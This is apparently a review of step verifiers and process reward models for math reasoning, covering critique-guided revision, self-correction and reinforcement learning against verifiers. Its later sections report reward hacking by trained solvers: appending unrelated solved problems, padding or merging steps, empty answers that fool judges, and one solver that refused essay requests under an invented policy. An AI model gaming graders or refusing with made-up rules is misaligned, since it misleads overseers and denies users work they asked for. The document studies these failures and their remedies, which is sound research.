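The Lean labels gave better results than the PRM800K labels on four of the five tests. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the Lean training data, so the results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence. In both, the verifier judges whole proofs, and guessing would score about 50. The untrained model probably scored only 37.1 on Hard2Verify because answers in the wrong format counted as mistakes, so part of the gain from either kind of training likely comes from better formatting. When the verifiers had to pick one of 16 olympiad proofs,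 the Lean-trained one chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K-trained one and 32.4% for a random choice.

The comparison doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones. PRM800K consists of solutions with short final answers, while the new dataset consists of proofs, and three of the tests are about proofs. Training on the same proofs with labels from a prompted judge would separate the effect of Lean's labels from the effect of training on proofs, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they haven't done this.

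On ProcessBench, the Lean-trained verifier scored 8.1 points below the one trained on PRM800K and barely better than the untrained model. PRM800K's solutions resemble those in ProcessBench, which may explain some of the gap. The team suspects that most of it comes from different standards, because their labels count any unjustified step as an error, while ProcessBench does so only if the missing justification makes the solution invalid. As they continued training one verifier, the number of flags it placed before ProcessBench's labeled first error rose from 158 to 379. That fits their explanation, but training on sound steps labeled as errors would also teach a verifier to flag errors too early.

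### When the check tests something else

The typical failure with all these tools is that the program or formal statement checks something other than the step. To check the false step in the zero-power problem, a verifier could write a program that raises several positive integers to the power 0, and it would print 1 every time. The output is right, but it confirms a rule that doesn't apply to the problem. A program that raised 0 to a positive power would show that the step is false, but to write it, the verifier must already have identified 0 as the base.

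Even a well-chosen calculation can miss the error in some steps. Suppose the problem asks for the largest value of $abc$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The solution says that by symmetry the maximum occurs when all three are equal, which gives $1/27$. A program can confirm the value and search thousands of other combinations without finding a larger one, because the answer is correct. But symmetry doesn't justify it. The expression $a^2 + b^2 + c^2$ is just as symmetric, yet equal numbers give its smallest value, $1/3$, and its largest is 1. The program misses this error because it checks only the conclusion. Lean would do better here, because a formal proof would need a valid reason why $abc \le 1/27$.

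Python also raises no error when correct code implements a wrong idea. Zi and colleagues tested a solver that used Python on 100 MATH problems needing more than four steps. It ran flawed reasoning without an error message on 21% of them, compared with 5% when they used their structured steps and checker.

A formal statement can differ in subtler ways from the sentence it translates, as one of LeanPRM-Bench's examples seems to show. The theorem concerns 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 25. The proof sorts them into 512 types, so that any two numbers of the same type multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 argues that as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two must have the same type, so one can keep setting such pairs aside. Lean rejected the formal version of this step, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the step doesn't justify its count of the pairs.

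As a count of pairs, however, the argument in words is sound. The formal version appears to count the different square roots of the pairs' products instead. The pairs 2 and 18, and 3 and 12, both multiply to 36, so they would be counted only once. The argument in words doesn't have this problem until step 6, which claims that there are enough different square roots. Step 6 is the first step that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged, but the benchmark marks both models wrong and gives full credit to a longer-trained LeanPRM verifier that flagged step 5. If this reading is right, that verifier has learned to reproduce an error in the translation.

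More systematic evidence about faulty checks comes from a different setting, in which AI agents write the checks for whole tasks instead of reasoning steps. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as changing a customer's account or fixing a bug, and asked them to write a program for each one that would accept every valid solution and reject the rest. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In the records the team analysed in detail, about nine in ten wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution they were given.

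In one banking task, the agent's program allowed only the operations on a list the agent had written. The list left out a harmless query that the bank's rules permitted, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. In another task, the program had to count office items and searched for them with a keyword list that didn't include headphones. Agents could test their programs before submitting them, but they often tested only solutions that fitted their assumptions. In other cases, they never confirmed that any valid solution passed.

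The results of these programs were final, whereas GenPRM can disregard the output of a bad program, so the acceptance rates don't apply to step verifiers. The cause probably does apply, because the model that misreads a step also writes the code to check it. Yin and colleagues suggest testing each check on solutions that differ in ways the task allows, though they haven't measured whether this helps. For a reasoning step, this would mean running the program on a correct version of the step and on one with a known error. In the zero-power problem, a program that only tests the rule about the power 0 would print the same result for both.

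## Do step critiques help a model repair its reasoning?

The software can show a critique to the solver, which then rewrites the solution to fix its mistake. In the zero-power problem, the critique would include the fact that the expression is 0 raised to a large positive power, and the solver could change its answer to 0. Alternatively, the software can delete the rejected step and have the solver write it again from the same point without seeing the critique. This second method uses only the verdict.

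### Rewriting with the critique in view

Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM-7B as a critic for two solvers, Gemma-3-12b and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four mathematics tests. They gave the solver only the critiques of steps that GenPRM-7B judged wrong. The solver then rewrote its solution, and the cycle ran up to three times. The solvers averaged 45.7% before any revision.

| Critic | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
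|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 46.3 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not trained to verify | 46.8 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 49.8 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

GenPRM's critiques added 5.8 points in total, 4.1 of them in the first round. The untrained critic, from the same family of reasoning models, added only 1.5 points, so most of GenPRM's gain probably comes from verifier training. More rounds didn't always help. On Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 36.5% after one round but was down to 34.9% after three.

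These averages don't show how many correct answers became wrong after revision. Yang and colleagues counted these losses separately from repairs for DeepCritic on 500 MATH problems. The solvers revised only the solutions that the critic rejected. All figures in the table are percentages of the 500 problems.

| Solver | Critic | Before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
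| Qwen2.5-7B | the solver itself | 74.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepCritic-7B | 74.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | DeepCritic-7B | 77.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 82.0 |

The 7B critic helped the 72B solver more than it helped a 7B solver. A stronger solver may make better use of the same critique.

The two solvers scored even higher with critiques from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at 80.0% and 83.4%, but those critiques often included the right answer, which the solver could simply copy. Instead of stopping at the first error as instructed, the model often went on to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore report these results separately. Any critic that solves the problem while checking it could inflate results in the same way.

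### What a false alarm costs

Whether revision pays depends on how often it fixes a wrong solution and how often it spoils a right one. The expected change in accuracy is

$$\text{gain} = q\,d\,r - (1-q)\,f\,b,$$

where

- $q$ is the share of solutions that are wrong,
- $d$ is the detection rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects,
- $r$ is the repair rate, the share of those that the rewrite fixes,
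- $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of right solutions that the verifier rejects, and
- $b$ is the share of those that the rewrite spoils.

Suppose the verifier detects 70% of wrong solutions and the solver corrects 30% of these. The verifier also rejects 10% of right solutions, and the solver makes 40% of these wrong. If 26% of the solutions are wrong at first, revision corrects 5.5% of all solutions and makes 3.0% wrong, so accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If only 10% are wrong at first, revision corrects 2.1% and makes 3.6% wrong, so accuracy falls by 1.5 points. At these rates, revision lowers the accuracy of any solver that is right more than 84% of the time before revision.

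The DeepCritic results give the two products $dr$ and $fb$ directly. With the 7B solver, revision repaired 18% of the wrong solutions (4.6 out of 26.0) and broke 1.9% of the right ones. If those rates held for other solvers, revision would help any solver that was wrong more than about 10% of the time. When the same solver critiqued itself, it repaired 3.1% of its wrong solutions and broke 3.5% of its right ones, so self-critique would help only a solver that was wrong more than half the time.

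Revising a strong solver's work risks making it worse, because most of its answers are already right. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) had general models with no critic training comment on each step of other models' solutions. Nemotron-3-Super, a solver listed at 90.2% on the 2025 AIME competition, scored 63.3% after one round of critiques from a slightly stronger model. Its best result was 80.0%, after two rounds. If 90.2% is a fair baseline, the first round turned at least about 30% of the right answers wrong, far more than in either DeepCritic experiment. The baseline may not be fair, because a single run on 30 problems can't score 90.2%, so the figure probably comes from several runs or a different setup.

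A critique with a correct verdict can still mislead the solver if its explanation is wrong. In the earlier problem about four consecutive even integers whose sum is a perfect square, DeepCritic rejected a true claim about $y$, the square root of the sum. It wrote that $y = 2k$ was enough, and that $x$, the first of the four integers, is an integer as long as $k^2 \ge 3$. A solver that relied on this could choose $k = 2$, which gives $x = 1$ and the sum $1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16$, where the four integers are odd instead of even.

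Solvers could also learn when to ignore a critique. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a training method in which the solver answers a science question, receives randomly chosen critical, neutral or supportive feedback, and answers again. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for a solver that never found the right answer and one that found it but gave it up after criticism. ReCrit's reward depends on both answers, so it can differ between these cases. In the formula, this training is meant to lower $b$ without lowering $r$.

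### Deleting the step and sampling again

StepWiser's search gives the solver up to five attempts at each chunk. Xiong and colleagues tested it on the 500 MATH problems and 1,000 held-out problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition mathematics. The table gives the 7B solver's results, with accuracy averaged over the two sets and discarded tokens counted per MATH problem.

| Verifier | Labels used to train it | Accuracy | Tokens discarded |
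|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.4 | 0 |
| Best step classifier | success rate plus change | 61.5 | 187 |
| StepWiser | any completion succeeds | 61.9 | 346 |
| StepWiser | success rate plus change | 63.2 | 426 |
| StepWiser | ratio of success rates | 63.3 | 295 |

The ratio labels gave the best result, although the lead of 0.1 points is too small to mean anything. They also led the solver to discard about 130 fewer tokens than the labels that did best on ProcessBench. (The paper's text gives 64.3 for those labels, but the two scores in its table average 63.2.)

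A classifier that writes no critique achieved 4.1 of the 5.9 points gained. This is plausible because the solver sees only the verdict, so a critique can help only by making the verdict more accurate. With the 1.5B solver, StepWiser raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.9%, compared with 35.2% for the best classifier. This solver discarded 885 tokens per problem and kept 596.

False alarms do less damage here than in rewriting. Suppose the solver writes a chunk correctly 75% of the time, and the verifier again rejects 70% of wrong chunks and 10% of right ones. Without the limit of five attempts, the accepted chunk would be right 90% of the time. Rejecting a good chunk mainly wastes tokens, because the next attempt is probably good too.

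But resampling works poorly when the solver keeps making the same mistake, which is when an explanation would help most. If the solver gets the chunk right only 10% of the time, the accepted chunk is right 25% of the time. A solver that always confuses the base with the exponent would write the false step in the zero-power problem five times in a row.

*ProCeedRL* (2026) combines the two methods to train AI agents. After each action, a critic reads the result and gives a score and a critique. If the score is too low, a model writes a replacement for that action. The agent keeps its earlier work, as in StepWiser's search, but here the model that writes the replacement also sees the critique.

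### The dispute over self-correction

By 2023, several papers had reported that models reason better when they criticise and revise their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on knowing the right answer. The software checked each answer against the reference and stopped the model from revising once the answer was right. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

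The expected-gain formula explains the difference. Knowing the right answer sets the detection rate to 1 and the false-alarm rate to 0, so revision can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Other gains from self-correction were due to poor initial instructions. In a constrained writing task, the feedback prompt had included more complete requirements than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after correcting itself.

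The main change since 2023 is that developers now train models specifically to critique. Self-critique without such training still does little for small open models. In the GenPRM experiment, three rounds of it raised Gemma's average from 48.9% to 50.8% but lowered Qwen's from 42.4% to 41.4%. In the DeepCritic experiment, it also made the solver worse. The 2023 result concerned models without outside feedback, so the success of trained verifiers doesn't contradict it.

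Self-critique can also fail because a model flags none of its own errors. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model checks its own answer and tries again only if it judges it wrong. A 1.5B Qwen model approved all its answers to 300 problems, so it never tried again.

### Revision or fresh samples?

The revision tables in GenPRM and DeepCritic and the search results in StepWiser don't include a baseline that uses the same amount of computation to generate new solutions and take the most common answer. Such a baseline can be strong even with a few samples. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with one response and 88.2% by voting over nine. When three copies of the model criticised each other's answers, also using nine responses in total, they solved 83.0%.

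Mirzaei compared seven methods with voting on Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using exact token counts that included the tokens spent on critiques. None of the methods was reliably better than voting with the same number of tokens. Even at 7B, two methods in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting. One was a version of Reflexion in which Mirzaei forced the model to try again every time. The experiment didn't cover trained verifiers, which Mirzaei treats as a different case.

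Chen's results are more favourable to critiques. With a critic running at a higher reasoning setting than the solver, step-by-step critiques scored 90.0% on AIME 2025. Critiques of only the final answer scored 80.0%, and a vote over five solutions, at roughly the same cost, scored 88.9%. With only 30 problems, the gap between 90.0% and 88.9% is almost no evidence that step critiques beat voting. Step critiques led voting more clearly on graduate-level science questions (by 5.0 points) and programming (by 8.3 points), but each of these results comes from a single run.

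Chen also describes the AIME result as a gain of 63.3 points, because the solver scored only 26.7% alone. That score must understate the solver's ability. The right answer needs at least two of five samples to win a vote outright, so a solver whose vote is right 88.9% of the time must be right in at least 36% of its samples.

Two papers from one group show that the result can depend on how researchers count computation. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions, put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then took a vote. This raised a 7B mathematics model's score on the MATH problems from 79.0%, for a plain vote over eight solutions, to 81.6%. A 1.5B model went from 29.4% to 58.0%. But the full procedure calls the model 104 times per problem, versus eight for the plain vote, and the researchers acknowledge that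 they held the number of solutions fixed, not the total computation.

The critiques accounted for little of this improvement. When Bilal and colleagues had the model revise without them, the scores were 80.4% and 55.6%. The 1.5B model's large gain may also have come partly from fixing badly formatted answers. Xiong and colleagues measured 44.2% on the same problems for single solutions from the instruction-tuned version of that model, well above the 29.4% that the plain vote reached here.

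The group's next paper, *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), counts all the computation. The model revises a solution until a revision repeats the previous version word for word, then starts a new solution, and the final answer again comes from a vote. With equal computation, plain voting could collect about six times as many votes. Revision tied with it on three of five mathematics tests and lost on the other two, by up to 7.3 points. Adding a separate critique step lowered accuracy on the MATH problems by 1.5 points and made no clear difference elsewhere. Revision was faster, though, because the model can check unchanged text in parallel. On a subset of the MATH problems, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting, at the same accuracy.

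Bilal and colleagues also measured *net repair*, the number of answers that revision fixed minus the number it spoiled, as a share of all revisions. Net repair predicted fairly well which method would win. When it was above 0.25%, their method beat voting by 1.3 points on average, and when it was negative, voting won by 8.7 points.

DeepCritic's net repair with the 7B solver was at least 3.2%, even if every solution counts as a revision. This is above the 0.25% threshold, which suggests that a trained verifier could make revision better than sampling afresh. But that threshold comes from models that revised their own work in a single call, without the added computation of a separate critic. DeepCritic critiques every solution, including those it accepts, and the solver could use that computation to generate more votes. None of these studies compares revision guided by a trained step verifier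 with fresh sampling using equal computation.

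## What happens when a model is trained against the verifier?

When a solver revises a solution or resamples a step, its weights stay the same, so a verifier's mistake affects only that solution. When reinforcement learning uses the verdict as the reward, a mistake also changes the solver's weights. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts a certain kind of flawed solution, which the solver writes once in a thousand attempts. This rarely matters in best-of-N, but in training the flawed solution gets a high reward and the next update makes similar text more probable. After a few hundred updates, the solver may write little else. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises while the quality it is supposed to measure stays flat or falls.

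### Verdicts in place of reference answers

Rahman and colleagues used their ScalePRM verifiers, which had learned from majority votes over critiques, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first fine-tuned the model on 113,000 problems to tag its steps and answer. They then applied GRPO to 17,000 other problems, sampling 16 solutions per problem. The reward was the final yes or no from a 14B verifier with fixed weights. In a comparison run, the reward came from software that checked each answer against the reference.

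The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Scores in the first column come from one solution per problem, and those in the second are averages over 16 sampled solutions.

| Reward | One solution | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Match with the reference answer | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Verdict, verifier labels steps only | 44.1 | 40.3 |
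| Verdict, verifier writes critiques | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The critique-writing verifier scores highest in both columns, beating reference answers by 3.5 and 3.8 points. The labels-only verifier has a tiny lead over reference answers in the first column and none in the second. Averaging over 16 solutions reduces sampling noise, but a second training run could still give different results.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the lead to the richer feedback in the critiques. However, as in StepWiser's search, the solver receives only the verdict, so a critique can help only by making the verdict more accurate or harder to exploit. The critique-writing verifier was slightly worse at locating errors on ProcessBench, but the reward doesn't depend on locating them.

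It is also surprising that training with an imperfect verifier worked better than training with reference answers. One possible reason is that checking only the final answer rewards solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning, and the verifier would reject some of these. Another is that the verifier had learned from a 32B model's critiques, so the solver indirectly benefited from that model's knowledge, while the run with reference answers did not. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

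Some control runs tested whether the gains came from the verdicts. With a coin flip as the reward, average accuracy on MATH-500 and two AIME competitions stayed at 29.7%, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement. Another run rewarded agreement with the most common of the solver's 16 answers. Accuracy kept pace with the reference-answer run at first, then collapsed after about 150 updates. The solver had learned to write the same wrong answer every time, which earned full reward because all 16 solutions agreed. Rewarding the solver's confidence in its own text led to a similar collapse.

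### Four ways to turn verdicts into a reward

The verdict-only reward is $r = F\,y$, where $y$ is 1 if the verifier's final verdict is yes and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 if the solution follows the required format and 0 otherwise. Every token in the solution shares the resulting GRPO advantage, $A$.

Rahman and colleagues also tried three rules that use the step labels. One adds the share of accepted steps to the reward:

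$$r = F\left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right),$$

where the verifier accepts $k$ of the $n$ steps.

Another, *Selective Advantage*, starts from the advantage for the verdict alone and removes it from steps whose labels don't fit:

$$A_j = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A \ge 0 \text{ and the verifier accepts step } j,\\ A & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and the verifier rejects step } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

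A sound step in a failed solution then goes unpunished, and a faulty step in a successful one goes unrewarded.

The remaining rule, *Global Step-Reward*, comes from *RL Tango*. Each step earns $c_i/n$, where $c_i$ is $+1$ for an accepted step and $-1$ for a rejected one. The software subtracts the mean $\mu$ of all the step rewards in the group, divides by their spread $\sigma$, and adds up the results from the current step to the end:

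$$A_j = 0.8\,A + 0.2\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{c_i/n - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

On MATH-500 and the two AIME competitions, Selective Advantage reached 44.0%, Global Step-Reward 41.2% and the verdict alone 41.1%. Adding the share of accepted steps gave the worst result. Step labels therefore helped under only one of the three rules that used them. All three rules also gave the solver new ways to raise its reward without solving more problems.

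### Appending a solved problem

The format requirement $F$ exists because of an exploit that appeared without it. One problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes at a given speed. The solver answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204, then added an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by $-\tfrac12$, which it solved correctly. The verifier gave the whole text the maximum reward.

With either step verifier, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while accuracy on the tests fell almost to zero, so writing critiques gave no protection against this exploit. A verifier that judged only the final answer worked until about update 400, then failed suddenly.

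The remedy was a check in ordinary code that gives a solution no reward unless it has exactly one answer tag and one boxed expression, with no text after the answer. This blocks the exploit but doesn't correct the verifier's underlying mistake of grading a problem other than the one asked.

### Padding a solution with trivial steps

When the reward includes the share of steps the verifier accepts, a solver can raise its reward by adding steps that are too simple to be wrong. For example, if the verifier rejects two steps of a solution, the solver can increase the accepted share by adding trivial steps, without fixing the two rejected ones.

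| Steps in total | Share accepted | Reward if the verdict is no | Reward if the verdict is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

The bonus can give a padded solution a large advantage, even though a padded solution with a "no" earns far less than any solution with a "yes". This version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which magnifies small differences when all the verdicts agree. If all 16 solutions to a hard problem fail, and 15 earn 0.32 while a padded one earns 0.38, the padded one gets an advantage of nearly 4. A single success among 15 failures would get the same advantage under the verdict-only reward.

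The solver's text changed accordingly. One problem asks for the sum of the bases $b$ above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The solver used 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 after 270. One of the 39 only instructed the reader to consider the number 17 in base $b$. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70.

Selective Advantage led to even more padding. Its formula can reward an accepted step when the solution succeeds but never penalizes one when the solution fails, so adding easy steps carries no risk. Rahman and colleagues also found that the verifier performed poorly on the longer solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, so the rule had little basis for selecting among steps.

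Other verifiers have the same weakness. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests five public step verifiers with edits that shouldn't change whether a solution is correct. Two of the verifiers, including Qwen's step classifier, were most sensitive to extra steps.

### Merging everything into one step

Global Step-Reward led the solver to do the opposite and put its whole solution inside a single step tag, so that one accepted step earned $1/1$ instead of several smaller amounts.

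Merging steps into one raises the normalised reward because each step is compared with steps in other solutions. The raw total doesn't change, since ten accepted steps with a reward of 0.1 each also add up to 1. Suppose the verifier accepts every step in a group of 16 solutions, 15 with ten steps and one with a single merged step. The average reward over all 151 steps is about 0.106. After normalisation, every step of the ordinary solutions falls slightly below zero, while the merged step gets about 12, which is still about 2.4 after multiplication by 0.2.

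Rahman and colleagues' remedy for both Selective Advantage and Global Step-Reward is to penalize the number of steps, but they don't give a formula for the penalties. That makes the 44.0% result hard to reproduce, since the same rule without penalties led to runaway padding. The verdict-only reward avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the number of steps.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the same merging of steps with a verifier trained without labels. Solvers trained against other step verifiers wrote empty or nonsensical responses. The researchers then used the unsupervised verifier's labels to fine-tune a verifier in the ordinary way. A solver trained against this new verifier no longer wrote empty responses, but it still put its full solution into one long step. This suggests that the type of exploit depended more on the labels than on the training method.

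### Keeping reference answers in the reward

In *RL Tango*, the verifier never has sole control of the reward. Zha and colleagues combine an advantage based on the reference answer with one based on the verifier's step labels:

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}.$$

With GRPO, the weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, so the step labels influence the solver mostly at the start. Zha and colleagues chose this schedule partly to limit reward hacking. The verifier also keeps learning from the solver's new solutions, so a weakness that the solver finds early may not last.

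After 200 updates, the solver averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for a solver trained the same way but with reference answers alone. It matched the second solver's final accuracy after 60 updates, though each update also required generating critiques and the verifier needed its own training. A longer run reached 49.5%. On the same five tests, ScalePRM's solver, which started from the same base model, averaged 48.9% without using reference answers in its reinforcement learning. The two projects used different training data, so these scores don't show which method is better.

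Zha and colleagues tested whether training the verifier alongside the solver mattered by freezing the verifier on a task that involves joining the last letters of words. The solver made no progress for the first 20 updates because the verifier's step labels were misleading. It improved once the reference answers dominated the reward, but still finished below a solver trained without a verifier. A poor verifier can therefore do lasting harm even when its weight in the reward is small and shrinking. Zha and colleagues also argue that sampled critiques make the reward harder to hack because they vary from one run to the next, but they didn't test this separately.

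*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that does not increase when a solver pads its reasoning. The solvers are reasoning models, which try several approaches before writing a final answer. A prompted judge, Qwen3-32B, looks for places where the solver detected a mistake, traces each mistake to its source and labels the steps in between. The software then merges neighbouring steps with the same label and gives each merged stretch a single reward, so ten trivial correct steps in a row earn no more than one.

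If a solution reaches the right answer, tokens in its correct stretches get exactly the advantage they would get if only the answer were rewarded, and tokens in its wrong stretches get less. If the answer is wrong, the penalty applies only to the steps used in the final write-up, and the other attempts get an advantage of zero.

| Solver | Before training | Reference answers only | With the judge's labels |
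|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.1 | 49.6 (4,250 problems) | 50.1 (700 problems) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 65.3 (2,000 problems) | 67.2 (1,070 problems) |

The method reached slightly higher averages on five mathematics tests while training on fewer problems, and judges as small as 4B worked almost as well for the 1.5B solver. But the problem counts make the method look more efficient than it was, because He and colleagues discarded solutions for which the judge's labels produced no reward. They also used test results to help choose which version of the 1.5B solver to report. The runs lasted only 140 and 214 updates of five problems each, so they provide little evidence of what a solver would find under longer training.

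### Solutions that say nothing

A verifier that only checks for wrong steps can accept a solution that makes no claims, because it contains no errors. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B solver on AIME problems with a step classifier as the only reward. With Qwen's 7B classifier, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, with the solver writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

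When trained against a classifier from the company Skywork, the solver wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose above 0.8 while its accuracy peaked at 3% or 4%. To separate style from content, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The test was harsh because a 1.5B solver can solve few AIME problems and had little chance to raise its reward with correct solutions. The test also didn't include verifiers that write critiques.

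Judges that produce text can fail in the same way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the GenPRM team) noticed the failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* when a solver's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was accepting phrases such as "Solution" as correct answers, even though it was given the reference answer. In tests of ten such empty responses on grade-school problems, it accepted them 87.6% of the time on average.

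Having the judge reason first and vote over five attempts didn't reliably prevent false acceptances. Across five test sets, it lowered the 72B judge's false acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Training on counterexamples worked much better. The team added the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, all labelled "no", to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting 7B judge accepted empty responses only 0.1% of the time and agreed with human graders about as well as before. The test phrases weren't in the training data, but they were a fixed list, whereas a solver in training can keep trying new text.

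A few reference answers can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a solver trained against an evaluator's answers eventually learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the right answer on 1% of the problems was enough to prevent this.

### Would a critique help a person notice?

Reasoning before the verdict can change the kind of exploit a solver finds. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained solvers on general requests, using judges that had learned to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges gave only a score, the solvers' rewards rose while the larger model's scores eventually fell, which exposed the problem. When the judges had also learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning, both the rewards and the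 larger model's scores rose.

The apparent success was another exploit. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, a Llama solver refused, invented a policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them used this strategy. The strategy still fooled the larger model after the researchers changed its instructions several times. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same solver scored 89.6% for creative writing, above several much stronger models.

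Liu and colleagues found the deception by reading the solver's responses, not the judge's reasoning. In ScalePRM, the exploit was visible in falling test accuracy, changing step counts and the solutions. None of these studies measured whether a critique makes an exploit easier for a person to notice.

Critiques may or may not help reviewers notice exploits. If a critique of the walking problem suddenly discussed matrices, it would give reviewers an obvious warning that a score of 1.0 would not. But a critique can also repeat the solver's deception in a more convincing form. In a related experiment, the solver invented extra requirements that its own response happened to meet, and GPT-4.1 treated them as the user's real requirements when it explained its choice. A direct test would give reviewers samples from training runs with known exploits, show the critiques to only half of the reviewers,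 and compare how many exploits each group finds in the same amount of time.

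## Do these verifiers work outside competition mathematics?

Most of the verifiers described so far were trained on mathematics problems with short answers and tested mostly on similar ones. Some gave solvers full reward for empty or irrelevant text, which shows how badly a verifier can judge text unlike its training data. Work in other fields also differs from that data, to varying degrees. The smallest change is to harder mathematics, where the solution is a proof with no final answer to check.

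### Proofs at the level of recent olympiads

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 problems from recent contests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmark contains 200 of these solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, and 78.5% of them answer open-ended questions. Mathematicians labelled every step, spending an average of 90 minutes grading each solution and 63 minutes reviewing it. They marked a step wrong if it lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier error. Judging by the published percentages, only 42 of the solutions are correct throughout.

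The last column below scores how well the verifiers find the first error, using the ProcessBench formula. The other two columns give the percentages of correct steps accepted and wrong steps rejected.

| Verifier | Kind | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | First-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | prompted judge | 94.4 | 78.7 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | prompted judge | 94.5 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
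| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 88.2 | 78.6 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | prompted judge | 97.5 | 43.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step classifier | 89.5 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | prompted judge | 98.4 | 10.1 | 2.5 |

The weaker verifiers fail mainly by approving almost everything. In one solution, Gemini treated an equality that holds at a single point as an identity between polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning this. It also accepted a step by Claude that covered only one of the cases the proof needed.

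Qwen's 72B classifier scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, more than twice its score here. The problems here are harder, but the solvers are also stronger and the standard of proof is stricter, so the drop doesn't reflect difficulty alone. The classifier's result is less certain than the others because its percentages fit a test on only 100 solutions, 18 of them sound, perhaps because the team used the rest to choose its cutoff. Picking one of about nine steps at random would score around 10. Pandit and colleagues describe the classifier's score as worse than random guessing because they use a baseline of 50, which suits a yes-or-no question.

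Longer reasoning helped more than extra critiques. With gpt-oss-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, the score for labelling steps rose from 59.7 at low reasoning effort to 70.9 at high effort. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort critiques barely changed the score, which is consistent with the short critiques missing the same errors.

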